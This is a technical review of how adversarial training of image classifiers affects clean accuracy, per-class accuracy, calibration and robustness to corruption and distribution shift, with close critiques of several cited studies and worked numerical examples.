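The measured loss in clean accuracy can double depending on which standard network is used for comparison. On ImageNet, robust networks trail the best standard network by 17.88 points, but part of that gap comes from differences in size, design and training data. Comparing them with a standard network of the same design gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. The 17.88-point gap is the relevant figure for a buyer who could use the best standard network instead.

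For 94 of the 184 networks with a design reference, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used that of a related design instead. For example, Bunzel used the standard accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 for the larger WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-10, these substitutions hardly affect the average loss in clean accuracy, which is 7.59 points with them and 7.92 without them.

On CIFAR-100, the figure of 17.47 is probably much too high, because a CIFAR-10 accuracy seems to have been used in the comparison. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its reference. That implies a reference of 95.34%, exactly the accuracy that the paper gives for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The similar WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.62 points. The figure from exact matches, 13.96 points, avoids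 this problem but is based on only ten networks.

Even exact matches don't completely isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the standard accuracies come from papers and model collections whose training recipes may differ. For ImageNet, Bunzel used accuracies from the original recipes. Better recipes now exist, so the gap to a well-trained standard network may be larger. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks in the L-infinity track were trained on extra data, which can hide part of the loss in clean accuracy.

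The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The most robust networks also have higher clean accuracy than most other robust networks. The top ten in the CIFAR-10 L-infinity track average 93.65%, about six points above the average for all 98 networks in the track.

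### Why accuracy and robustness can rise together

Hesse and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much broader set of 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They measured each network's clean accuracy, calibration, class balance, three kinds of robustness and number of weights, as well as whether it relied on the object or its background and whether it relied on shape or texture. They then combined these nine properties into a single score, QUBA. A study of this size was feasible because none of the tests required retraining.

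Written out, with $A$ as clean accuracy, their measure of adversarial robustness is

$$\mathrm{AR}=\sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{FGSM}}}{A}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{PGD}}}{A}}$$

For example, a network with accuracy of 80% on clean images, 40% under FGSM and 10% under PGD has ratios of 0.5 and 0.125, so its score is 0.25.

Hesse and colleagues compared 11 pairs of standard and adversarially trained networks with corresponding designs, and ran all the networks themselves under one protocol. With adversarial training, average clean accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74, while average relative robustness rose from 0.12 to 0.52. The eight-point loss in accuracy is close to Bunzel's figure of 8.52 points for ImageNet. Multiplying average clean accuracy by average relative robustness suggests that the share of all images classified correctly under these attacks rose from about 10% to 38%.

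Yet across all 326 networks, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have higher relative robustness. This is compatible with the result for the 11 pairs, which reflects the effect of adversarial training on a given design. The 326 networks also differ in architecture, training data and pre-training, and some of these differences improve both properties.

Suppose five standard networks have clean accuracies of 70%, 74%, 78%, 82% and 86%, and relative robustness of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Adversarially training the 82% network produces a sixth with 75% clean accuracy and a relative robustness of 0.52. The training lowers clean accuracy by seven points, but the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness across all six networks is still 0.66.

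The study includes training changes that improved both accuracy and relative robustness. In 25 pairs, networks that started from self-supervised pre-training, which needs no labels, had an average accuracy of 0.84 and a relative robustness of 0.24, compared with 0.81 and 0.16 for the networks without it. In 13 pairs, semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled images, raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82 and relative robustness from 0.13 to 0.20.

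The positive correlation is weak evidence against Tsipras and colleagues and weak evidence for Yang and colleagues, though Hesse and colleagues use it to argue both points. Tsipras and colleagues derive a limit on what a classifier can achieve in one task, and networks far below such a limit can improve in both accuracy and robustness. Most of the 326 networks also have almost no robustness under AutoAttack, so the correlation largely compares networks that a capable attacker could fool on nearly every image.

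An earlier study, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), found the opposite pattern among 18 ImageNet networks. On its fitted curve, the L-infinity change needed to fool a network shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The study measured the size of the change instead of relative robustness, and its networks were older. When Hesse and colleagues used similarly small sets of networks, they reproduced most of the earlier findings that conflicted with theirs, so the choice of networks can reverse such a correlation.

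### How the loss falls on individual classes

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class, so Yang and colleagues suggest the stricter goal of maintaining accuracy in every class.

Benz and others, and Xu and others, found that adversarial training makes accuracy less equal across classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) reports that Benz and others showed one network's robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 points between classes. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports that the disparity affects both clean and robust accuracy, and that adjusting the weight of each class in the training loss to reduce it lowered overall performance.

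The effect on ImageNet is smaller in the 11 pairs of Hesse and colleagues. They calculate the standard deviations of accuracy and average confidence across classes, subtract each from 1, and take the geometric mean of the results, so a perfectly even network scores 1. Adversarial training lowered this score, called class balance, from 0.80 to 0.78. The statistical evidence for this drop is weaker than for the loss of accuracy, and an average over 1,000 classes gives little information about the worst-affected ones. Class balance also rises with accuracy across the 326 networks, so part of the drop may accompany the lower accuracy.

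Shah and colleagues looked at robustness class by class in 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2 changes and five ImageNet networks. They did not measure how much clean accuracy each class had lost. Their method gives a correctly labelled image the score

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\Big(\sigma_y-\max_{j\ne y}\sigma_j\Big)$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $\sigma_j$ that of another class. A mislabelled image scores zero. They average the scores for each class and call the difference between the highest and lowest class averages the Robustness Disparity Index.

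"Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, while "automobile" was the strongest in 10. The networks were trained with many different methods, so this consistency suggests that some classes are harder to protect than others. Cats look more like dogs than cars look like any animal, so a smaller change may be enough to make a network mistake a cat for a dog. In the bell-curve model of Dobriban and colleagues, the most robust classifier may never predict a class that lies between two others.

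Networks with higher average scores also had a larger disparity index. This is partly a matter of scale, because doubling every class's score also doubles the difference between the highest and lowest. The result therefore doesn't show that making a network more robust leaves its weakest class worse off.

Shah and colleagues call $g(x)$ a certified lower bound on the L2 change needed to alter the label, but its value depends on the temperature, a number by which they divide the class scores before computing the probabilities. For class scores of 2, 1 and 0, $g(x)$ is 0.53 at a temperature of 1 and 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5. At a low enough temperature, $g(x)$ is close to its maximum of 1.25 for every correctly labelled image, although neither the labels nor the distances to adversarial examples have changed. So $g(x)$ can rank classes by the network's confidence, but it doesn't prove how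 large a change the network itself can withstand.

An evaluator can find out which classes lose accuracy by comparing the robust network's clean and robust accuracy on each class with a standard network's. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for an accuracy near 50%. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the margin is about 14 points. With so few images in each of 1,000 classes, some classes will appear to lose a lot of accuracy by chance, so the evaluator needs more images of any class that matters for the application.

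## The effect on calibration

Many systems act on a classifier's confidence as well as its label, for example by sending every image with a confidence below 80% to a person. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated. Adversarial training changes both the labels a network predicts and its confidence in them, and findings differ on whether it improves calibration.

### Expected calibration error

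The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|A_b-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of images, $A_b$ is the accuracy in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is the average confidence in the bin. Hesse and colleagues use 15 bins, but this example uses 1,000 images and three bins, which are enough to show the calculation.

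| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33% | 100 | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| 33% to 67% | 300 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 67% to 100% | 600 | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 6.0 |

The ECE is 8.5%. The network is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but ECE doesn't reflect the direction of each gap. The network is overconfident overall, with an average confidence of 73.5% and an accuracy of 67%.

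The ECE depends on how the tester chooses the bins. If the tester merges the two lower bins, their opposite errors mostly cancel and the ECE falls to 6.5%. Errors can also cancel between classes, since a bin may contain both cats on which the network is overconfident and trucks on which it is underconfident. Bins with few images tend to raise the ECE. In a bin of 100 images at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated network's accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about three points through chance alone.

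A network can have a low ECE without its confidence scores being useful. If it gives every image a confidence of 67% and is right 67% of the time, its ECE is zero, but no one can use those scores to decide which labels to check.

Because fixed bins have been criticised, Hesse and colleagues also compute the adaptive calibration error, which uses equally filled confidence ranges, treats each class separately and then averages over the classes. On ImageNet this average is tiny, because most of the 1,000 class probabilities for an image are close to zero. The probabilities add up to 1 and only one class is correct, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed 2/1,000. Hesse and colleagues report the geometric mean of this error and the ECE. That mean can't exceed about 0.045, so a score of 0.006 is not comparable to an ECE of 0.006.

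### Clean, attacked and shifted images

A network can be well calibrated on one set of images and badly calibrated on another. Suppose a standard network has 95% accuracy and 97% average confidence on clean images, and an attack reduces its accuracy to zero while its confidence stays at 97%. Its ECE rises from at least 2% to 97%, because ECE equals average confidence when every prediction is wrong.

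Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with standard networks of the same designs. They warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, because a network that is mostly wrong can score well just by having low confidence. So they also used the area under the ROC curve to test whether confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table gives the results for one pair of CIFAR-10 networks.

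| Images | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Attacked with Square Attack | 0.91 | 0.98 |

On clean images, confidence predicts errors slightly better in the standard network than in the robust one. Under PGD, the standard network is usually more confident when it is wrong than when it is right, so using high confidence to identify correct predictions would do worse than chance.

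The robust network's high scores under attack may not hold against an attacker who expects someone to check the confidence. Grabinski and colleagues describe Square Attack as stopping as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where confidence tends to be low. An attacker could instead continue until the network gives the wrong label with high confidence.

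Grabinski and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images. The robust networks were much less overconfident than the standard ones, and their confidence generally predicted errors better. It predicted errors worse when the corruption changed an image's colours or contrast, as fog and brightness corruptions do.

### Whether adversarial training improves calibration

The main results seem to contradict one another.

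| Study | Networks | Measure, on clean images | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabinski and colleagues | CIFAR-10 pairs | A form of ECE | 0.674 | 0.189 |
| Croce and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | ECE | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Hesse and colleagues, reproduction | A few older ImageNet designs | ECE | 0.272 | 0.088 |
| Hesse and colleagues, main comparison | 11 ImageNet pairs | Geometric mean of two errors | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

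The first two rows give roughly similar figures for robust networks but not for standard ones. The 0.674 can't be an ordinary ECE. Most of the standard CIFAR-10 networks are about 95% accurate, and Grabinski and colleagues describe them as highly overconfident. A network that is overconfident in every bin has an ECE equal to its average confidence minus its accuracy, which here is at most 0.05. The paper's definition includes an exponent that can give the worst bins more weight, and a large exponent would explain the high figure. The 0.04 from Croce and colleagues is more plausible as an ordinary ECE.

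The claim that robust networks are less overconfident doesn't depend on this figure. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, which can fall while calibration gets worse. For example, a standard network might be 95% accurate, with an average confidence of 97% when right and 85% when wrong, and a robust network 85% accurate, with an average confidence of 70% when right and 45% when wrong. The robust network is far less overconfident by this definition. But its overall average confidence is 66%, almost 19 points below its accuracy, while the standard network's is about one point above its accuracy.

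Croce and colleagues found that most of the RobustBench networks trained for L-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10 were significantly underconfident. A likely reason is that these networks learn their confidence from attacked images, which they often misclassify, so their confidence is too low on clean images.

A network's design also affects its calibration. The highest ECE in the RobustBench analysis, 70%, belongs to a network that rescales its internal features and final weights to a fixed length. Grabinski and colleagues found that this design gives unusually low confidence even without adversarial training, so adversarial training alone can't explain the 70%.

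The two ImageNet comparisons by Hesse and colleagues differ in networks and scale. The reproduction used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WRN-50-2, all older residual designs similar to the networks in the earlier study. The main comparison includes ResNet-50 and WRN-50-2, but its other nine pairs use newer designs, six of them versions of ConvNeXt. In one newer pair, the vision transformer ViT-B, the combined error rose from 0.0034 to 0.0072.

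The reproduction supports a lower ECE for robust versions of the older designs, but it is weaker evidence that the standard versions were overconfident. The usual versions of the three standard networks average about 75% accuracy, so overconfidence alone could produce an average ECE of at most 0.25. The average of 0.272 is above that limit, which suggests that at least one of the networks was underconfident, perhaps because it came from a newer training recipe.

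The main comparison doesn't establish a change in either direction. The rise from 0.0056 to 0.0068 is significant only at $p<0.2$. If adversarial training had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large in up to one experiment in five. Hesse and colleagues call the rise a "trend" in their main text, but in an appendix they write that adversarial training "impairs calibration" across a broad set of models. This evidence is too weak to support the claim in the appendix.

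They also found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration across their 326 networks, but this is weak evidence about adversarial training, because few of the networks were trained that way. The size of the training set had a clearer effect. Training on the larger ImageNet-21k lowered the combined error from 0.0048 to 0.0026 for convolutional networks and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 for transformers, both significant at $p<0.05$.

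### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can correct much of a network's calibration error after training. The evaluator divides all class scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the predicted labels stay the same. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87. The evaluator tries different temperatures on labelled images kept out of training and uses the one that gives the best calibration.

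Croce and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised each network's ECE. This temperature was below 1 for most of the L-infinity networks, which confirms that they were underconfident. Scaling greatly reduced the gap between robust and standard networks but didn't remove it. Some networks trained for L2 robustness started out better calibrated than the standard network, and scaling removed that advantage. Much of the difference in calibration therefore comes from the overall size of the class scores, so a high ECE before scaling is a poor reason to reject a robust network.

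A single temperature can't correct opposite errors in different classes. If a network is overconfident on cats and underconfident on trucks, raising $T$ improves calibration on cats but worsens it on trucks. A temperature fitted on clean images may also be wrong for attacked images or for images from a different camera or hospital.

Anyone who scales a network should still attack the original version, because the larger scores from a low temperature can cause gradient masking.

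### Images that are easy to attack

Calibration also varies from image to image. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, studied standard networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each test image, they used an attack to estimate the smallest L2 change that would alter the predicted label. They sorted the images by this distance into ten equal groups and measured each group's accuracy, confidence and ECE on the unaltered images.

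Accuracy and confidence were both lower on images that were easier to attack, but confidence did not fall far enough to match accuracy. The networks were generally most overconfident on the easily attacked images, while the ECE on the hardest images to attack was close to zero. The most easily attacked ImageNet images were a partial exception, with fairly good calibration. The predicted probabilities for easily attacked images also varied more between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

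An image that is easy to attack lies close to the decision boundary, where a network ought to be unsure. Qin and colleagues built a training method on this, called AR-AdaLS. It extends label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain answers. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. AR-AdaLS sets the amount of smoothing separately for images that are easy and hard to attack:

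1. Attack the training and validation images, and sort each set into ten groups by the size of the change needed.
2. Train for one pass through the data, starting with a target of 1 for the correct class.
3. In each validation group $r$, compare average confidence with accuracy, and adjust the target $t_r$ for the matching training group:

$$t_r \leftarrow t_r-\alpha\,(\mathrm{conf}_r-\mathrm{acc}_r)$$

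4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.

If a group has 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the target drops by 0.01. The network trains only on unaltered images, so the method is meant to improve calibration rather than robustness. The table gives the ECE on clean test images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
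| Label smoothing, same for all images | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.64% | 2.27% |
| Several standard networks averaged | 0.90% | 2.21% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 2.37% | 7.95% |

The last method trains the network to have low confidence on adversarial examples. It barely changed the ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images and raised it on clean CIFAR-100 images, so low confidence on adversarial examples does not guarantee good calibration on clean ones.

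AR-AdaLS helped more on corrupted images, cutting the average ECE from 16.7% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.7% to 6.9% on ImageNet. Averaging five standard networks did about as well on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images (6.5%) and better on the corrupted ImageNet images (4.2%), but it requires running five networks for every image.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also target confidence directly. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) adapts PGD and Square Attack to change a network's confidence without changing its predicted label. An underconfidence attack reduces the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up, and rejects any step that would change the label. An overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on correctly labelled images and raises it on mislabelled ones,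 so the attacker needs to know the true labels. A fourth attack moves the network's confidence on each image towards a random target.

The next table shows how the adapted Square Attack affected two kinds of network that had not been adversarially trained. The traffic signs come from a German benchmark.

| Network and images | Accuracy | ECE before | After underconfidence attack | After maximum miscalibration attack |
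|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 5.2% | 54.0% | 60.6% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 6.4% | 57.2% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 97.2% | 1.9% | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | 94.7% | 4.0% | 45.9% | 51.9% |

The underconfidence attack on ResNet-50 cut its average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 91.6% to 46.5%, using an average of 74 queries per image. Overconfidence attacks changed the ECE of these networks much less, because most of their labels were correct and already had high confidence. But if a system sends low-confidence images to human reviewers, raising the confidence of a single wrong label could keep that error from being reviewed. Underconfidence attacks could overwhelm the reviewers with correctly labelled images.

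Obadinma and colleagues call an L-infinity change of 0.05 a low noise level, but it equals 12.75/255, more than one and a half times the standard CIFAR limit of 8/255. Their results don't show how much an attacker could harm calibration at that limit. Robust accuracy doesn't show this either, because it counts an image as a success whenever its label stays correct, regardless of the model's confidence.

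Detectors of adversarial images often missed these attacks. On CIFAR-100, one detector had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 for ordinary Square Attack images, meaning it separated them perfectly from clean ones, but only 0.71 for the underconfidence version. The results varied a lot, though, and the same detector scored 0.99 on traffic signs against the PGD version of the maximum miscalibration attack.

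Obadinma and colleagues compared many defences, including temperature scaling, ordinary adversarial training and three leading CIFAR-100 networks from RobustBench. They also proposed two new ones. One trains the network on images from confidence attacks. The other, compression scaling, is applied after training and maps low confidences to higher ones. It was the strongest defence overall, but it assumes that an accurate classifier should usually be confident, so it may also raise confidence on images that really are doubtful. They conclude that the defences still have significant limitations.

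Obadinma and colleagues describe earlier work on certificates that uses randomized smoothing to prove a lower bound on a classifier's confidence, or a limit on its calibration error under attack. In their own test, confidence attacks hardly changed the proven lower bound on confidence but did affect the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

### What an evaluator should report

Calibration results should include the expected calibration error (ECE), the number and type of bins, and the number of images. They should also include average confidence minus accuracy, because ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, and the two need opposite corrections. A robust network with an ECE of 20% is probably underconfident. Evaluators should report these figures and the accuracy separately for clean, attacked and shifted images, and state the attack's goal and stopping rule.

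A fair comparison also gives the ECE of both the robust and the standard network before and after temperature scaling. The evaluator should fit a separate temperature for each network on images outside the test set, then use that same temperature for the attacked and shifted images. If the application uses a confidence threshold, the evaluator should also run underconfidence and overconfidence attacks within the threat model's budget and count how many images cross the threshold in each direction. ECE is an average, so it doesn't measure how many wrong labels would get through without review.

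## The effect on accuracy under corruption and distribution shift

A deployed classifier can also encounter images that are difficult for reasons other than an attack. A camera lens may fog over, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a user may upload a drawing instead of a photograph. Findings differ on whether adversarial training also improves accuracy on such images.

### Tests of corruption and shift

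ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated weather such as fog and snow, and digital artifacts such as those from JPEG compression, each at several strengths. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10.

Tests of domain shift use images in a different style. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs given the texture of paintings. Hesse and colleagues add two sets that reduce objects to edges or silhouettes. They score a network by the geometric mean of its relative robustness (accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on clean images) across the five sets.

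The shifted sets contain different pictures from the clean set, so this ratio is not the share of correct answers that a network keeps, and it can exceed 1. The vision-language network CLIP-L/14 has a clean accuracy of 0.76 and a ratio of 1.04, so it is slightly more accurate on the shifted sets than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Resampled test sets, such as ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, are a milder test. Researchers collected new images for them in much the same way as the originals. People are about equally accurate on ImageNetV2 and the original test set, according to work cited in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), so an ideal classifier should be too. ObjectNet, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet, is harder. It shows household objects photographed in people's homes, from unusual angles and against unusual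 backgrounds.

### Effective robustness

Networks with higher clean accuracy are usually also more accurate on shifted images. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks and fitted a line to the standard ones. Clean accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) examined such trends with about 3,000 trained networks and 100,000 evaluations.

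A higher score on shifted images may therefore reflect nothing more than higher clean accuracy. Effective robustness removes this influence. If network $f$ has accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ on the original test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ on the shifted one, its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that the trend among standard networks predicts. The trend is a straight line only after each accuracy $a$ has been converted to its logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$.

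Suppose the line puts the logit of shifted accuracy 0.8 below the logit of clean accuracy. A standard network with 80% clean accuracy (logit 1.39) would then have 64% accuracy on the shifted images (logit 0.59), and one with 70% clean accuracy would have 51%. If adversarial training changes the first network's accuracy to 70% on clean images and 55% on shifted ones, its effective robustness is about four points, the difference between 55% and 51%. Its accuracy on the shifted images is still nine points lower than the standard network's 64%.

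Taori and colleagues therefore also report the difference in shifted accuracy between a network and its standard counterpart. They call this "relative robustness", though it is a subtraction and not the ratio that Hesse and colleagues use. On video, adversarially trained networks had positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. The video test uses the neighbours of a chosen frame, which look nearly identical to a person, and counts the network as correct only if it labels all of them correctly. On one set of videos, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate than the standard ResNet-50. On another set, average effective robustness was 4.9 points, and the ResNet-50 versions were 0.7 points less accurate than the standard one.

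The result also depends on the networks used to fit the line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits one line to networks trained on ImageNet and another to networks trained on YFCC-15M, a different image dataset. A network trained on other data may lie above the ImageNet line simply because the ImageNet test set is a poor measure of what it has learned.

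Most training methods in the study by Taori and colleagues gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which added one or two points for some of the most accurate networks. A large dataset alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of $-0.23$ points.

### Why the correlations conflict

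Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy were also more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, on CIFAR-10.1 and on CINIC-10, which takes its images from a different source. They note that higher robust accuracy often came with higher clean accuracy, which could by itself produce the correlation. The correlation is mostly among robust networks, so it doesn't show how they compare with standard ones. On CIFAR-10-C, however, robust networks tended to be more accurate than the standard network, especially those trained to resist L2 changes.

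*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that error under attack was highly correlated with error on artificially corrupted images. It was also correlated with error on natural shifts, but clean accuracy fully explained this correlation. Once a network's clean accuracy is known, its robust accuracy therefore adds almost no information about how it will perform under natural shifts.

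Hesse and colleagues first tested networks like those in an earlier study that had reported positive correlations. In these networks, adversarial robustness had a correlation of 0.65 with corruption robustness and 0.69 with robustness to changed domains. Across all 326 networks, neither correlation was significant, with $p$-values of 0.84 and 0.15.

Some kinds of training in the larger set raise one form of robustness but lower another. The table gives averages from matched groups in the same study. The last three columns are relative to clean accuracy.

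| Change in training | Clean accuracy | FGSM and PGD | Corruptions | Changed domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pre-training | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Larger training set, transformers | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Vision-language training | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
| A1 recipe | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

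A few such networks can hide a strong correlation among the others. For example, if four standard networks score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 under attack and 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 on changed domains, their rank correlation is 1. Adding a vision-language network with scores of 0.06 and 1.00 and an A1 network with 0.45 and 0.30 lowers the correlation across all six to $-0.2$, although it is still 1 among the first four.

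Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial robustness was negatively correlated with robustness to corruption and to distribution shift among convolutional networks, but positively correlated among transformers. The negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the usual version of ImageNet, not the larger ImageNet-21k. Networks trained with the A1 recipe or its two shorter versions may account for much of it, since they score unusually high under FGSM and PGD attacks but unusually low on shifted images.

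The A1 results need checking. At a ratio of 0.06, these networks label only about 5% of corrupted images correctly, compared with about 40% for the standard versions. This is surprisingly low for a recipe with strong image augmentation and normal clean accuracy. A mismatch in image preparation during testing could cause this, and would also distort the correlations.

As with clean accuracy and calibration, matched pairs are a better test of what adversarial training does.

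### Eleven matched pairs

Hesse and colleagues compared 11 pairs of standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They report that the adversarially trained networks had higher relative accuracy on changed domains (0.63 versus 0.60) but lower relative accuracy under corruption (0.62 versus 0.66). Multiplying these figures by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images that the networks label correctly.

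| Images | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82% | 74% |
| Changed domains | 0.82 × 0.60 = 49% | 0.74 × 0.63 = 47% |
| Corrupted | 0.82 × 0.66 = 54% | 0.74 × 0.62 = 46% |

In absolute terms, the apparent gain on changed domains becomes a loss of about two points. Rounding can't change which figure is higher, but the products of averages are only approximate, and a difference this small could be due to chance. The rise in the ratio is not significant either, even at the paper's loosest threshold of $p<0.2$, yet the paper lists better robustness to changed domains among the benefits of adversarial training. The fall in the ratio under corruption is also not significant. In absolute terms, accuracy under corruption falls by eight points, mostly because clean accuracy is lower.

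Differences between training recipes can be much larger than the average effect of adversarial training. Two adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-B have ratios of 0.62 and 0.80 on changed domains, although their clean accuracy is almost equal. A buyer should test the particular network instead of assuming that adversarial training will help or hurt.

Adversarially trained networks look better when judged by effective robustness. The study also includes a group of 12 standard networks with an average clean accuracy of 0.77. By the same multiplication, these label about 43% of the changed-domain images correctly, fewer than the adversarially trained networks do, even though the adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy. This rough comparison suggests that adversarially trained networks lie above the trend for changed domains, as they did on video frames. But lying above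 the trend is no benefit to someone who can choose the standard version of the same network.

A possible reason is that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. Hesse and colleagues tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape rose from 29% to 72% with adversarial training. Silhouettes and edge drawings have almost no texture, so a network that relies on shape should do better on them.

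### Reliance on backgrounds

A network may also rely on what surrounds an object. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can increase this reliance. They distinguish core features, which determine the label, from spurious features, such as the water behind a duck, which only accompany the label in the training data.

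Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number from features with weights $\theta$. If the features and the noise follow bell curves, the expected squared error under attack is

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical error without an attack, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2$. The term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the furthest an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can move the prediction. The attacker's norm $p$ determines $q$ through $1/p+1/q=1$, so $\|\theta\|_q$ is the largest absolute weight against an L1 attacker, the Euclidean length of the weights against an L2 attacker, and the sum of the absolute weights against an L-infinity attacker.

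Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature almost always have the same value. A model can give the core feature a weight of 1 or each feature a weight of 0.5. Both weightings predict about equally well without an attack. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker can move the prediction by the following amounts.

| Attacker's norm | Core feature only | Weight split between both |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
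| L2 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| L-infinity | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under L1 and L2, the attacker has to divide the budget between the two features, so training favours splitting the weight between them. An L-infinity attacker can change both features by the full budget, so splitting brings no benefit unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, the same contribution needs a weight of only 0.17, and the attacker's reach falls from 0.20 to about 0.13.

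The split makes predictions worse when the usual association breaks, as with a duck on grass. If the core feature is 1 and the spurious one is $-1$ on its original scale, the two halves cancel and the split model predicts 0, while the core-only model still predicts 1.

Moayeri and colleagues measured how much 20 adversarially trained ResNets rely on image backgrounds. Half were trained against L2 changes and half against L-infinity changes. The test used ImageNet-9, which shows objects from nine broad classes on a background from either the same class or a random one. A larger drop in accuracy on random backgrounds means that a network relies more on the background. The drop was larger than in the standard networks for nine of the ten L2 networks but only five of the ten L-infinity ones. The L2 ResNet-50 trained against the largest changes lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became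 random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. That network is an extreme case, since its accuracy on clean ImageNet images had fallen from 75.80% to 56.13%.

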